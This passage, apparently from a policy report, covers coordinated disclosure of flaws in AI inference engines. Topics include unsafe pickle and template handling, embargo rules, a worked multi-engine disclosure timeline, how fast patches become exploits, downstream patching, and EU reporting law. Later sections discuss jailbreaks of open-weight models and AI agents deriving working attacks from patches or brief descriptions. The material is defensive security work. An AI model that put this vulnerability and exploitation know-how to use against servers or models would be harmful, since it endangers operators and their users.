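Engines have also repeatedly mishandled chat templates, but there is no sign that copying caused this. Jinja2, the library that runs most templates, offers an ordinary environment and a sandboxed one that limits what a template can do. Both work equally well with a benign template, so a developer who picks the ordinary one may never notice the mistake.

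In 2024, a mistake in llama-cpp-python let model files run commands. The same mistake turned up in SGLang in April 2026, in a feature that ranks documents by their relevance to a query. The Hacker News reports severity scores of 9.7 and 9.8 out of 10 for the two flaws, and links them to a flaw that vLLM fixed in late 2025.

vLLM's flaw was less serious. vLLM's *Security Advisories* describes it as resource exhaustion, which means that an attacker could overload the server but not take it over, and rates it moderate. A second vLLM flaw, recorded in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2012* (2026), let any logged-in user do something similar through the template options in a request. Only the llama-cpp-python and SGLang flaws are really the same mistake. The vLLM flaws show that templates can cause trouble in other ways, which a search for missing sandboxes could easily overlook.

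### Would a search have found the copies?

Before Meta released its fix, Oligo could easily have searched other engines for the same code, because their code is public and recv_pyobj is an unusual name. vLLM's flaw goes back to version 0.5.2, released in July 2024, so the code was already there when Oligo wrote to Meta that September.

Checking the results would have taken longer. Using pickle is reasonable between trusted processes on one machine, so for each match the finder has to work out who can reach the connection and whether the engine checks the sender. Searching for one function name also misses similar functions. In some of SGLang's later flaws, the code called pickle directly, and in one it used dill, a similar format, as CERT/CC noted in May 2026. The finder should look for any place where data from the network reaches a loader that can run code. An AI model can help trace these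 paths, but a person still needs to confirm them.

Searching a dozen engines for the flaw might take a few days. Oligo could have reported it to Meta at once and warned vLLM privately a few days later, which would have given vLLM's maintainers months more to prepare. Asking Meta to hold its fix until every other engine had one would have been harder to justify, because Meta had a fix in 11 days and nobody knew how long the others would take.

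A search in 2024 for templates running outside a sandbox would have been just as easy, but it couldn't have found SGLang's flaw because the vulnerable code didn't exist yet. That code handles rerankers from the Qwen3 family, which Alibaba released in 2025. SGLang's image and video module is also newer than Meta's fix, so a search at the time of that fix would have missed it too.

Each project therefore needs a way to stop the mistake from returning. SGLang added a warning about pickle to its contributor guide in March 2026, but this only helps contributors who read it. An automatic check that rejects unsafe calls in proposed changes would be more reliable, and it could also catch fixes that are removed by accident. On one of SGLang's side branches, a developer merging two versions of the code accidentally deleted 137 lines, including the new restricted loader, although the main version kept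 it.

### vLLM's rules for fixes and early warnings

vLLM has a written procedure that decides which flaws its developers fix in private. vLLM's *Security Policy*, in its June 2026 version, has four levels of severity, which roughly follow CVSS, a standard scoring system that runs from 0 to 10.

| Severity | Usual score | Typical flaw | Where developers write the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 9.0 or above | A stranger can take over the server through the network | In private |
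| High | 7.0 to 8.9 | An attacker can run code, but only in special set-ups | In private |
| Moderate | 4.0 to 6.9 | An attacker can disrupt the service | In public |
| Low | Below 4.0 | A minor leak, or a flaw that requires privileged access | In public |

An earlier version of vLLM's policy had the same severity levels but no rule about whether to fix flaws privately or publicly. The project now argues that less serious flaws don't need an embargo and that working in public brings quicker review and adoption. That is sensible for a flaw in vLLM alone, but it can cause problems when several engines share a flaw, because their maintainers may disagree about how serious it is. Meta scored the Llama Stack flaw at 6.3, while the security company Snyk scored it at 9.3. Under vLLM's rules, the lower score would lead to a public fix and the higher one to a private fix.

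If one engine's developers rate a shared flaw as moderate and fix it in public, they may reveal a critical flaw in another engine. All the projects should therefore handle the flaw according to the highest severity that applies to any of them. vLLM's policy allows this, because its security team can depart from the usual approach when it needs to coordinate with others.

The rules on prenotification have also changed. When vLLM introduced it in August 2025, only distributors of open-source operating systems could join, according to Sidhpurwala (2025), in *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project*. Now any organisation that ships or uses vLLM can apply if it meets at least one of three conditions:

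- It runs vLLM on a substantial scale.
- It has an established security team and thorough compliance procedures.
- It contributes actively and consistently to the project.

The security team decides on each application separately. It sends warnings by private email and can remove an organisation that reveals a flaw early. Warnings may also cover moderate flaws, though these warnings are less useful when the fix is already visible in public code.

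A large host could qualify easily, and a small host might qualify by contributing code, but an ordinary user of a desktop tool depends on the tool's developer to join. The conditions also don't mention other engines. SGLang adapted code from vLLM, but its developers would qualify only if they shipped or used vLLM themselves. A list of projects known to have copied vLLM's code, with a security contact for each, would fill this gap with little work.

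NVIDIA handles reports through a company-wide security team. The policy for RAPIDS, NVIDIA's collection of data-science libraries, commits this team to acknowledging reports and coordinating fixes and their disclosure. A finder who cannot easily reach the developers of one NVIDIA product can turn to this central office, which has paid staff. vLLM's security team has only four named members, but its policy describes in much more detail how outsiders can get an early warning.

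On 24 November 2026, the llama.cpp project released a fix for a flaw that VulnCheck disclosed two days later, according to Faisal (2026) in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*. The flaw, rated 9.8, was in an optional component that spreads a model across several machines, and it could let a stranger run code on the server.

Users who install every new build had the fix before the announcement. But attackers could also read the code change during those two days, and a desktop tool that updates its copy of llama.cpp every two weeks might still have had the flawed version. If other engines had shared the flaw, the early release could have exposed their users too.

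### Early access for paying members

vLLM doesn't charge for its warnings. Since mid-2026, several companies have built businesses around early access to fixes for open-source software. Chainguard, which sells secured versions of such software, runs a coalition called Athena whose members include Cloudflare, Cisco and JPMorganChase. Members submit flaws they have found, often with AI. When Athena launched in June, each submitter could decide who would learn of a flaw and how long the embargo would last, as reported in Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches*.

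Chainguard removes duplicates and builds repaired versions of the software. Members can use these for 30 days before the flaw becomes public, according to Chainguard's *Athena*. Security and network companies also receive the details so they can block attacks on people who haven't installed a fix. Athena then passes the flaw to Akrites, a non-profit programme run by the Linux Foundation, which works with the original project. If the project has no active maintainer, Akrites can maintain the software itself.

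Saini, in *Security and Vendor response*, objects that organisations able to pay get protection first for software that everyone relies on. The article discusses Lightwell, a $5 billion project from IBM and Red Hat that sells repaired versions of software by subscription and at first limited its premium tier to financial companies. Saini accepts that attackers may turn a published patch into a working attack within hours, but wants to know how long members have a fix before it reaches the public project, and what share of the flaws ever get fixed there. No company had published either figure.

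The second figure may be low. Chainguard's *Expanding Athena* puts it at about 6 per cent for one major, unnamed programme, and estimates that even well-run disclosure might reach at most half of all projects.

Chainguard replies in *Follow the money* that members get protection "earlier for them, never later for anyone else". It accepts flaws for free from anyone who sets no conditions, and charges those who want an embargo or control over who is told. It argues that this encourages shorter embargoes, and that finders would take their flaws elsewhere if it refused all conditions. The network companies pay nothing, and some of them protect hospitals and water plants that could never install a patch in time.

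This is a good defence of sharing flaws with companies that can protect many other people, but it is less convincing on the 30 days. If a fix is ready and Chainguard could publish it today, everyone else gets it later than they could have. The case for that delay depends on whether it lets network companies protect the public or the original project prepare a release. If it mainly gives members a head start, the public bears a risk for little in return.

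The pricing could also cause problems for a finder who wants several engines to publish on the same day. Chainguard charges for accepting an agreed date and a limited list of recipients. Without those conditions, it decides when to tell others.

*Patching the Commons* compares four such programmes using their own descriptions. It found that two of them, Akrites and OpenAI's Patch the Planet, give nobody a members-only head start, and that maintainers had no real power in governing any of the four. For a flaw shared by inference engines, a free warning a few days ahead, sent to the organisations that can protect the most users, would bring most of the benefit of giving 20 or 30 companies a month's access, with far fewer chances for a leak.

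### A worked example with four engines

In this invented example, a finder discovers that a stranger can take over a server running engine A by sending it a single message. The finder suspects that other engines have the same code.

**Searching for copies.** The finder reports the flaw to engine A at once, asks its maintainers to keep their fix private for now, and allows three days for the search. The finder downloads the code of 12 engines and searches for text from the vulnerable file, for the unsafe function and for other loaders that can run code. Of the 40 matches, 27 only open files that the engine wrote itself, and nine accept messages only from the same machine. The remaining four are the original flaw in engine A and one copy each in B, C and D. A desktop tool, E, also has the flaw because it includes engine B.

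**Telling the other developers.** On day 3 the finder tells the developers of engines B, C and D, and asks CERT/CC to coordinate. Each team learns that other engines are affected, but gets their names only after agreeing to the embargo. The finder sends all three reports on the same day because any of these teams could reveal the flaw by fixing it in public. The finder tells E's developers later because they can't do much until B has a fix. If E contained its own altered copy of the code, the finder would tell them on day 3 as well.

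By day 7, maintainers of three engines have estimated when they will be ready. D's maintainers haven't replied, so the finder tries a second contact and CERT/CC tries a third.

| Engine | Servers in use | Fix ready |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | Day 10 |
| B | 30,000 | Day 14 |
| C | 10,000 | Day 28 |
| D | 10,000 | Unknown |

**Choosing a common date.** A's maintainers could publish on day 10, but this would show attackers how to break into the other three engines. Waiting is also risky, since someone else may find the flaw while A's users are still unprotected.

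Let r be the daily chance that someone attacks a vulnerable server while the flaw is private, and R the chance once it is public. Waiting one more day leaves all N servers at the lower risk, r. Publishing leaves the U servers that have no fix at the higher risk, R. Waiting is therefore better when

U × R > N × r, or R/r > N/U

On day 10, N is 100,000 and U is 50,000, so waiting is better if publishing would more than double the daily risk. This threshold changes as more engines become ready.

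| From | Servers without a fix if everyone publishes | Waiting is better if publication multiplies the risk by more than |
|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 50,000 | 2 |
| Day 14 | 20,000 | 5 |
| Day 28 | 10,000 | 10 |

Nobody has measured R/r for inference engines. For an attack that takes a single message, R seems likely to be more than five times r, so it makes sense to wait for C. If a second finder reported the flaw on day 15, that would suggest r was higher than everyone thought and weaken the case for waiting.

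The calculation assumes that operators install fixes immediately, which many don't. The publication date also needs an upper limit, such as the 45 days that CERT/CC normally allows. Without a limit, if publication multiplied the risk by 20, following the formula would mean waiting until D had a fix, even though D may never have one and its users could protect themselves by restricting network access.

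The projects choose day 30, which gives C two spare days. A month is also realistic for many open-source projects. Coopersmith reported that GNOME, which makes a desktop environment for Linux, cut its deadline from 90 to 30 days in August 2026 because most of its maintainers who fixed flaws under embargo did so within the first 30 days.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The finder reports the flaw to engine A and starts searching for copies |
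| 3 | The finder tells B, C, D and CERT/CC |
| 7 | The projects give their estimates, and the finder and CERT/CC try new contacts at D |
| 10 | A, B, C and CERT/CC agree on day 30 and on rules for delays and leaks |
| 16 | B gives its tested fix to the developers of desktop tool E, who need about a week |
| 26 | A, B and C warn the main hosts privately |
| 28 | The finder repeats the search, in case another project has copied the code |
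| 30 | A, B, C and E release their fixes at the same hour, and CERT/CC publishes a note covering all five projects |

The projects agree in advance that if one of them misses the date, it can't hold up the rest indefinitely. Suppose C finds on day 27 that its fix breaks an important model. It can ask for one extension of up to seven days if it shows the others a working draft and explains what remains. If it still isn't ready on day 37, everyone else publishes, and CERT/CC includes instructions in its note for C's users on how to restrict access to their servers.

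D's maintainers get no extension because they never replied. CERT/CC's note lists D as vulnerable and gives its users the same workaround. Leaving D out would be worse, because attackers could find its copy of the flaw as easily as the finder did, while its users might assume they were safe. CERT/CC sends D's maintainers the other engines' fixes before publication, in case someone there is reading the messages.

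If news of the flaw leaks early, the response depends on how much has become public. If an outsider only asks why engine B has changed its network code, the projects avoid confirming anything and bring the disclosure date forward to the earliest day when most users would have a fix. If someone publishes enough to identify the flaw, or attacks begin, the embargo ends at once. Every project with a fix releases it within 24 hours, without waiting for the others to agree, and those without one publish the workaround.

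If a second person finds the flaw and reports it privately, the embargo still holds, and CERT/CC should invite that person to join it, share the credit and help test the fixes. The disclosure date can then move earlier but not later, because a second discovery makes it more likely that an attacker has found the flaw too.

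## Releasing the fix and publishing the details

As the llama.cpp case showed, attackers can read an open-source fix before many users have it. A developer usually proposes the change in public, and users receive it only with a later release. Until then, attackers can see from the change which lines the maintainers considered unsafe and work backwards to the flaw.

Experienced people used to need days to turn a published patch into a working exploit. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how a researcher named Anand did it in half an hour with a language model, starting from patches for React, a widely used web framework.

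### Probes within ten minutes

Attackers may try to exploit a flaw before the fix is released. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes a flaw in cohttp, a library for building web servers in the OCaml programming language, that could let a stranger read files a server was not supposed to share. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who works on the library, proposed the fix in public so that more people would check it. Within about ten minutes, his own website was receiving requests that matched the flaw.

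OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026) dates the private report to 11 August and the public change to 14 August. The fixed release came about a week later, so users could not yet install it when the requests began.

The timing could be a coincidence, because automated scanners have long sent this kind of request to many kinds of web servers. Madhavapeddy's experiment is stronger evidence. Before publishing the fix, Madhavapeddy directed an AI agent to the affected code and named the general type of problem. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, found several related flaws, and the agent built a working attack on a local server in under a minute. Madhavapeddy knew where to look, however, and an outsider who had heard only a rumour would have had less information.

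Older research also suggests that a short description helps a great deal in exploiting a flaw. Madhavapeddy cites a 2024 experiment in which an agent based on GPT-4 exploited 87 per cent of 15 known flaws when it had their public descriptions, and 7 per cent without them.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, sides with the maintainers who have given up on embargoes, and favors quick, public fixes for flaws found with language models. But the cohttp fix was public, and if the requests were a response to it, that gave attackers a week's head start.

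PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, suggests that maintainers consider how much a patch reveals. They could, for example, reorganise the surrounding code in an earlier release, so that less stands out in the security release. This might slow down a human reader, but an AI model comparing the two versions could still notice the change. The reorganisation could also hide the fix from people who build on the software, which is the problem Perez raised.

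Maintainers who fix a serious flaw in private can avoid giving attackers this head start by building the release packages in advance and publishing the code, packages and advisory within the same hour.

### From advisory to attack

Attackers can move quickly once an advisory is out, even against little-known software. LMDeploy, an inference engine from Shanghai AI Laboratory, has far fewer GitHub followers than vLLM or Ollama. In April 2026 its maintainers disclosed a flaw that let a stranger send requests through the server into the private network behind it. The security company Sysdig ran a vulnerable version on a honeypot, a decoy server that records attacks. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that the first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared in GitHub's main database.

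The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes, looking for cloud credentials, databases and administrative controls. Nobody had published attack code, but Sysdig argues that the advisory gave enough detail to build the attack, because it named the vulnerable file and parameter and described the missing check.

Sysdig measured the 12 hours from the main advisory, although LMDeploy's own GitHub page had carried the advisory since 18 April, about three and a half days before the attack. Sysdig left out those days because outsiders can't easily search such pages. However, it set up its decoy only after the main advisory appeared, so it would have missed any earlier attack.

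Sysdig also measured two other cases that Madhavapeddy cites. Attackers attacked marimo, a programming notebook for Python, nine hours after its advisory, and Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, after 20 hours. A security company is more likely to write about fast attacks than about flaws that nobody exploits, so these three times shouldn't be taken as averages. But they show that a host that installs updates monthly can be far too late.

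Madhavapeddy also quotes a figure from *M-Trends 2026*, a report by Google's security firm Mandiant. The average time from patch to exploitation was minus seven days, compared with about 63 days in 2018 and 2019. The average is negative because attackers often exploited flaws before a patch existed. It is therefore weak evidence of how fast attackers copy a published fix, and it covers only flaws that somebody exploited.

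Some of the people probing AI servers already collect information they could use to choose targets. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that imitated vLLM, Ollama and LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests on to different models. In four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses, and the first malicious one came within five hours. Roughly three-quarters of the requests were for details such as a list of models or the software's version. Many of the senders may only have wanted free computing power, but anyone with a list of servers and their versions can find the vulnerable ones on the day a flaw becomes public. Lenhard's company, Vectoral, uses the data for its fraud-detection product.

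### Following the fix downstream

A fix in an engine's code usually has to pass through several more hands.

1. The engine's maintainers publish a release and upload it to sites such as PyPI, from which people install Python software.
2. Makers of desktop tools and operating systems add the fix to their own versions, test it and publish an update.
3. Whoever maintains a container image rebuilds it. A container image is a sealed bundle of a program and everything it needs to run. Images built last month still contain the old engine, and a running container keeps its old contents until somebody replaces it.
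4. Hosts test the new version with each model they serve, then restart their servers, usually a few at a time to avoid an outage.
5. People with private installations install the update if they hear about it.

Each step between a fix's release and its installation can add days. At the end of August 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* still listed cohttp as vulnerable in every Debian version it covered, although the library's developers had already released their fix. If a desktop tool takes ten days to adopt a new engine and its users take another ten to update, attackers have 20 days to use the published details.

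A week after the release, the finder can download the main desktop tools and container images and check which engine version each contains, which takes only a few minutes. Writing to the makers of the outdated ones may do more good than publishing another technical article about the flaw.

Private servers are the hardest to reach. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Qiu and Li (2026) scanned the internet for Ollama servers from February 2025 to February 2026 and recorded 152,137 addresses. For each of five known vulnerabilities, between 0.43 and 2.90 per cent of the addresses running a version older than the fix later upgraded in place.

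The true share of owners who updated is probably higher. More than a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day, and a server that moved to a new address before its owner updated it wouldn't count as an upgrade in place. Other servers may have gone offline. But the researchers saw old versions throughout the year, so disappearing servers don't fully explain the measured share.

Tools used alongside the engine are often just as outdated. The figures below come from Wang and colleagues' survey and cover public servers that responded to its checks.

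| Software | Servers that responded | With a known, remotely exploitable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 8,103 | 5,534 (68%) |
| Open WebUI, a chat interface | 15,873 | 12,097 (76%) |
| Dify, an application builder | 16,077 | 8,809 (55%) |
| RAGFlow, which lets models search documents | 1,535 | 1,288 (84%) |
| Gradio, which makes web pages for models | 5,150 | 454 (9%) |

Wang and colleagues inferred most of these flaws from version numbers, so they may have counted some servers whose owners had repaired the software without changing its version. Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify account for 91.6 per cent of the vulnerable servers in the survey. If these three projects displayed a prominent warning about security updates, it could reach most of the administrators who need one, once they had installed a version that includes it.

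Some servers would remain open to attack even after an update. The security company Wiz found that 294 of 3,074 LiteLLM gateways accepted the example administrator key, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026). Such a gateway can reveal its owner's keys for paid AI services. Ordinary bug fixes don't help, but a new release could require the owner to choose a different key before it starts.

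Xu and colleagues found that cloud and hosting companies run most of the networks with the largest numbers of Ollama servers. These companies know who rents each address even when an outside researcher can't tell. A coordinator can send them a list of vulnerable addresses and ask them to warn their customers, which may reach far more owners than an advisory on GitHub.

### What to put in the advisory

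The standard advisory form suits ordinary software better than AI systems. It has fields for the affected package and versions, the severity, the type of weakness and whether a fix exists. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examines 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related tools. About a fifth had no fix when the researchers collected them, so readers of those advisories needed another way to protect themselves.

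The form has no field for whether the software runs a language model or how the model exposes the flaw, so Shifat and colleagues had to check the documentation of all 133 affected packages. They found that 33 had little or nothing to do with language models. They also describe an advisory for the spacy-llm library that correctly classifies the flaw as code injection. But that label doesn't show that an attack can arrive through a prompt template, so a company might check its network settings and never look at its templates.

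Of 100 advisories examined closely, 37 involved more than one kind of AI-related risk. In a typical combination, an attacker manipulates the model with a prompt, and the software then passes the model's output to a tool that can run commands. The underlying coding mistakes were familiar, so maintainers can use existing catalogues of weaknesses and mostly need to add a few sentences about how an attack would reach the code.

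For an inference engine, the advisory should cover:

- the affected versions, the first fixed version, and any desktop tools or container images known to include the flaw
- the features or settings that make a server vulnerable, and whether they are on by default
- who could attack: a stranger on the network, a logged-in user or the publisher of a model file
- whether the attack depends on a particular model, template or file format
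- a workaround, and what will stop working if people use it
- whether the fix removes the cause or only turns off a feature
- whether anyone is known to have exploited the flaw

An invented example shows how short this can be:

> Versions 2.0 to 2.3 let a stranger run commands on your server if you have turned on multi-machine mode, which is off by default. Version 2.4 removes the unsafe code. If you can't update today, you can turn the mode off or allow connections only from your own machines. Our container images from before 6 May contain the old version. We know of no attacks.

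The example doesn't name the faulty file or show the unsafe code. Someone who reads the patch can still find the flaw, but leaving these details out avoids describing it for attackers. Some finders publish the technical details later, as Project Zero and Anthropic do after a set delay.

Maintainers shouldn't delay the advisory to wait for a CVE identifier. Willison (2026) quotes the maintainer of rclone, a file-copying tool, who used to receive identifiers from GitHub in two or three days and now waits three or four weeks. The project releases its fixes with a note that the identifier is pending. Other maintainers can do the same, as long as they add the identifier to the advisory and the release notes when it arrives.

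### When the first fix is incomplete

vLLM had to publish a second advisory for CVE-2025-62164, a flaw in a feature that lets users send a prompt as ready-made numbers instead of text. The first fix turned the feature off by default but left the cause in place. Anyone who turned the feature back on was still vulnerable. According to GitLab's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), the second advisory, dated 8 January 2026, covers versions from 0.10.2 up to but not including 0.13.0, which contains the further fix.

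Turning off a risky feature is a sensible emergency measure because it protects most users at once. But users who need the feature are the most likely to turn it back on, so the first advisory should include a plain warning that it is still unsafe and should not be re-enabled.

The second advisory could have been clearer too. Its text mentions only denial of service, in which an attacker crashes or overloads the server, but its severity score of 8.8 is based on an attacker also being able to read and alter data. GitLab lists it under a GitHub number instead of a new CVE identifier, so a company that had already marked CVE-2025-62164 as fixed might not have looked again. When a fix turns out to be incomplete, the maintainers should publish a new advisory, correct the original, and tell everyone who received the first warning.

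A finder can help prevent this by testing the proposed fix with the vulnerable feature switched on. For a flaw in how the engine loads data, that means trying the other ways the same data can reach the same code.

### When the flaw is in the model

There is no fix equivalent to version 0.13.0 for a jailbreak that works on the original weights. The developer can publish a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights), and others can reduce the harm in different ways, but each remedy reaches a different group.

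| Remedy | What it reaches | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint | People who download it, and customers of hosts that switch to it | Old downloads, their quantized copies, and models fine-tuned from them |
| Corrected template | People who download the new file or replace the template themselves | Files already on disk, and the weakness in the weights |
| Safer engine default | Everyone who updates the engine, even if they use old model files | Other engines, and people who change the setting |
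| Filter at hosts | All customers of the hosts that install it | Other hosts, private copies, and attacks the filter misses |
| Warning on the model page | People who read the page before downloading | Past downloaders, and programs that download automatically |
| Removal from the hub | People who would have downloaded the model there later | Existing copies, and conversions or mirrors elsewhere |

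A new checkpoint is the only remedy in the table that changes the weights, but it creates work for others. Redistributors have to convert it again. A company that fine-tuned the old weights on its own documents has to repeat the training and testing. Application builders may hesitate to switch because the new model answers ordinary questions differently. The developer can reduce this work by publishing quantized versions on the same day, tested first because quantization can undo some of the improvement in refusals.

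A safer engine default works well for template problems. When a model file contains a template known to be faulty, the engine can warn the user or load a corrected one. This works even for files downloaded long ago, which neither the redistributor nor the hub can change. The engine's maintainers would need to keep a list of faulty templates and give users who deliberately customised a template a way to override the default.

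Removing a file from the hub is the right response if the file is malicious. It is usually a poor response to a weakness in a popular official model, because it also removes the page where a warning would appear, and people will find the same weights elsewhere without one. If few people have downloaded the model and the possible harm is severe, early removal could still prevent most copies from being made.

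A filter, like the protective templates described earlier, protects only services whose operators choose to use it. Suppose hosts handle 60 per cent of a model's use, hosts with three-quarters of that share install a filter, and the filter stops 80 per cent of jailbreak attempts. If attempts were spread evenly across all copies of the model, the filter would stop 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.80, or 36 per cent of them. But people who want harmful answers will move to copies without a filter, so the share could fall well below that. The filter would still stop 80 per cent of attempts on a company's chatbot that runs on a filtered host. The developer should explain both the limited overall effect and the benefit to filtered services when it announces a filter.

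### How much to publish

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues in *Securing AI* that disclosures of machine-learning flaws should tell users more. Patches for these flaws are often expensive and only partly effective. If the vendor can't properly fix the system, users have to decide how to protect themselves or whether to use it at all. The paper therefore recommends that disclosures put protective measures ahead of patches, and that they inform users and their security teams rather than mainly the vendor.

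CSET also recommends including proof-of-concept exploits, which are working demonstrations of an attack. Organisations often adapt a model to their own needs, so a flaw in the base model may or may not affect their version, and trying the attack can be the only way to find out. The case for including exploits is strong for open-weight models, because people quantize and fine-tune them in many ways. An operator can't rely on the developer's results alone, since quantized copies of the same model changed in opposite directions in the tests described earlier.

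CSET considered exploits fairly harmless because attacks on machine learning tended to be brittle and often failed outside the laboratory, for example when the lighting changed. This reasoning applies less well to open-weight models, because an attacker can download the same weights, test jailbreak prompts privately until one works, and then use it on any service that runs the model. A published prompt remains useful to attackers for as long as old copies stay in use, which may be years. This is the main objection to full publication. It is much weaker for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the details can be published once the fix is in place.

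Full publication is still the best choice for some model flaws. If a redistributor shipped a faulty template by mistake, the finder can publish the file's hash, the difference between the templates and all the test results as soon as a corrected file is available. Users can then check their own copies. The details barely help a would-be criminal, because anyone who runs the model privately could already have changed the template.

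At the other extreme, the finder could tell only the developer and publish nothing. Hosts would then have no filter, and application builders could keep choosing the model for sensitive work. Publishing nothing makes sense only when the possible harm is extreme and even a vague warning would probably lead others to the method. Even then, the main hosts and the relevant government bodies need to know.

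For most jailbreaks, a better compromise is to publish a warning first and a general account of the method later, as in the schedule proposed earlier. Operators would still need a way to test their own copies, as CSET recommends. The developer or a coordinator could run the private prompts against an operator's service and report how many succeeded. This avoids publishing the prompts, but the operator could still read them in the server's logs, so the tester should offer this service only to organisations that agree to keep them secret. Such testing also won't reach hobbyists, who would have to rely on published failure rates for common quantized versions.

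Releasing details in stages may protect less than it seems to. In Madhavapeddy's experiment, an AI agent needed only the affected code and the general type of flaw. A capable model might also be able to turn a short description of a jailbreak into working prompts, but this needs testing because jailbreaks differ from software flaws. The first warning should therefore give no hint of the technique. Before publishing the general method, the finder should test whether an AI model can recreate the attack from the draft description. If it can, the finder should cut the description or wait until the main hosts have tested their filters against new variants as well as the original prompts.

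## Legal reporting duties and protection for researchers

An embargo binds only the people who agree to it, and it doesn't excuse them from legal duties to report flaws. Since September 2026, companies that sell software in the European Union have had 24 hours to tell the authorities when they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws within two days, whether or not anyone has exploited them. A group that plans to keep a flaw secret for 30 days therefore needs to know which members must report it sooner, and to whom.

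### The EU's 24-hour clock

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers "products with digital elements", which broadly means hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties in Article 14 started on 11 September 2026. These duties apply to manufacturers, the Act's term for those who put such products on the market under their own name. Manufacturers must report an exploited vulnerability in three stages.

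| Deadline | What the manufacturer reports |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after becoming aware | An early warning, with the EU countries where it knows the product is available |
| 72 hours after becoming aware | The general nature of the flaw and the attack, and what users can do |
| 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | A full description, the severity, the fix and anything known about the attacker |

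The duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission, so a finder's demonstration on their own computer doesn't count. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that a manufacturer becomes aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. The first sign may be a customer complaint or a news report. The duty covers old products, including those the manufacturer no longer supports, but not attacks the manufacturer knew about before 11 September.

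Manufacturers file their reports on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each report goes to ENISA and to a national response team, which passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. The team can delay passing it on in exceptional circumstances, for instance when the flaw is already under coordinated disclosure. The European Commission set detailed conditions for such delays in December 2025, according to its *Cyber Resilience Act* page. In a few especially sensitive cases, ENISA receives only partial information at first. The manufacturer still has to file on time even when the team delays sharing the report.

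The manufacturer also has to tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. If it doesn't do so in time, the national team can. The warning need not be public, but one sent to thousands of customers is unlikely to stay secret. Once an EU manufacturer confirms an attack, an embargo will probably last only a few more days.

In October 2023, while the Act was still a draft, more than 50 security experts objected to the 24-hour rule in an open letter. They feared that governments would collect details of unpatched flaws, which attackers could steal or intelligence agencies could use. The option to delay sharing partly addresses this concern. The rule also covers only flaws that at least one attacker already knows about, although a leak could still reveal them to many more.

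### Volunteers, stewards and companies that sell an engine

The Act applies to software supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so its effect on an open-weight model service depends on how each party makes money.

| Party | Position under the Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|
| Unpaid maintainer of an engine | No reporting duty if the maintainer doesn't monetise the software |
| Contributor to someone else's project | None |
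| Organisation that gives an engine sustained support | Lighter duties as an "open-source software steward" |
| Company that sells a desktop tool containing the engine | All the duties of a manufacturer |
| Host that sells only remote access | Usually outside the Act, though other laws may apply |
| Model hub | Hosting open-source software doesn't by itself make it a supplier |

Accepting donations doesn't make a volunteer a manufacturer if the donations only cover costs and the volunteer doesn't intend to make a profit. Charging more for technical support than it costs to provide can make them one. A maintainer who starts a small consultancy around an engine should therefore check whether they would count as a manufacturer before taking the first customer.

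Stewards are organisations, such as foundations, that play a main role in keeping an open-source project viable when others use it commercially. They must have a security policy that encourages developers to handle vulnerabilities well, and they must report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in October, gives 11 December 2027 as the start date for stewards' reporting duty. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) describes this duty alongside that of manufacturers, which could suggest that both began in September.

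Hugging Face, which employs llama.cpp's core maintainers, could well be a steward of that project. It is less clear whether a company that lends an engineer for a few months would be one too, because the Commission's final guidance doesn't clearly exempt organisations that give only incidental support, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. The European Union doesn't allow fines against stewards. But manufacturers that break the reporting rules face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

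According to Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the July 2026 guidance, a company that sells a product built on vLLM must report a flaw in vLLM only if attackers can exploit it in that product and have done so. The company therefore needs someone who can quickly work out whether its product runs the vulnerable code.

From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must also tell the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written. The guidance directs manufacturers to the maintainer's own reporting channel, which helps keep the flaw private. They don't have to report if they can confirm that the maintainer already knows, if the component has no maintainer, or if they no longer rely on the original project for updates.

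Under this last exception, a company that runs its own altered copy of an engine could legally fix a flaw in the copy without telling the original project, which might then keep the same flaw. Such a company should report the flaw anyway, because copied code can spread flaws between projects, as it did with ShadowMQ.

Under the full rules, a manufacturer is also still responsible for a flaw in a component when the component's maintainer doesn't respond. If the Act doesn't cover the component's developers and they don't help, the European Commission expects the manufacturer to disable the affected function, replace the component or write a patch itself. A company that sold a product containing SGLang in 2028 would have to do one of these things if the maintainers ignored a report, as they apparently did in 2026.

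Most hosts come under different laws. NIS2, another EU cybersecurity law, requires medium-sized and large cloud companies to report significant incidents. If an attacker obtains customers' conversations, the organisation responsible for that personal data may have 72 hours to tell the data protection authority. Banks may have as little as four hours to report an incident after classifying it as major. As of September 2026, EU legislators were still considering a proposal for a single entry point for all these reports, which would leave the different deadlines in place.

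### What the AI Act adds

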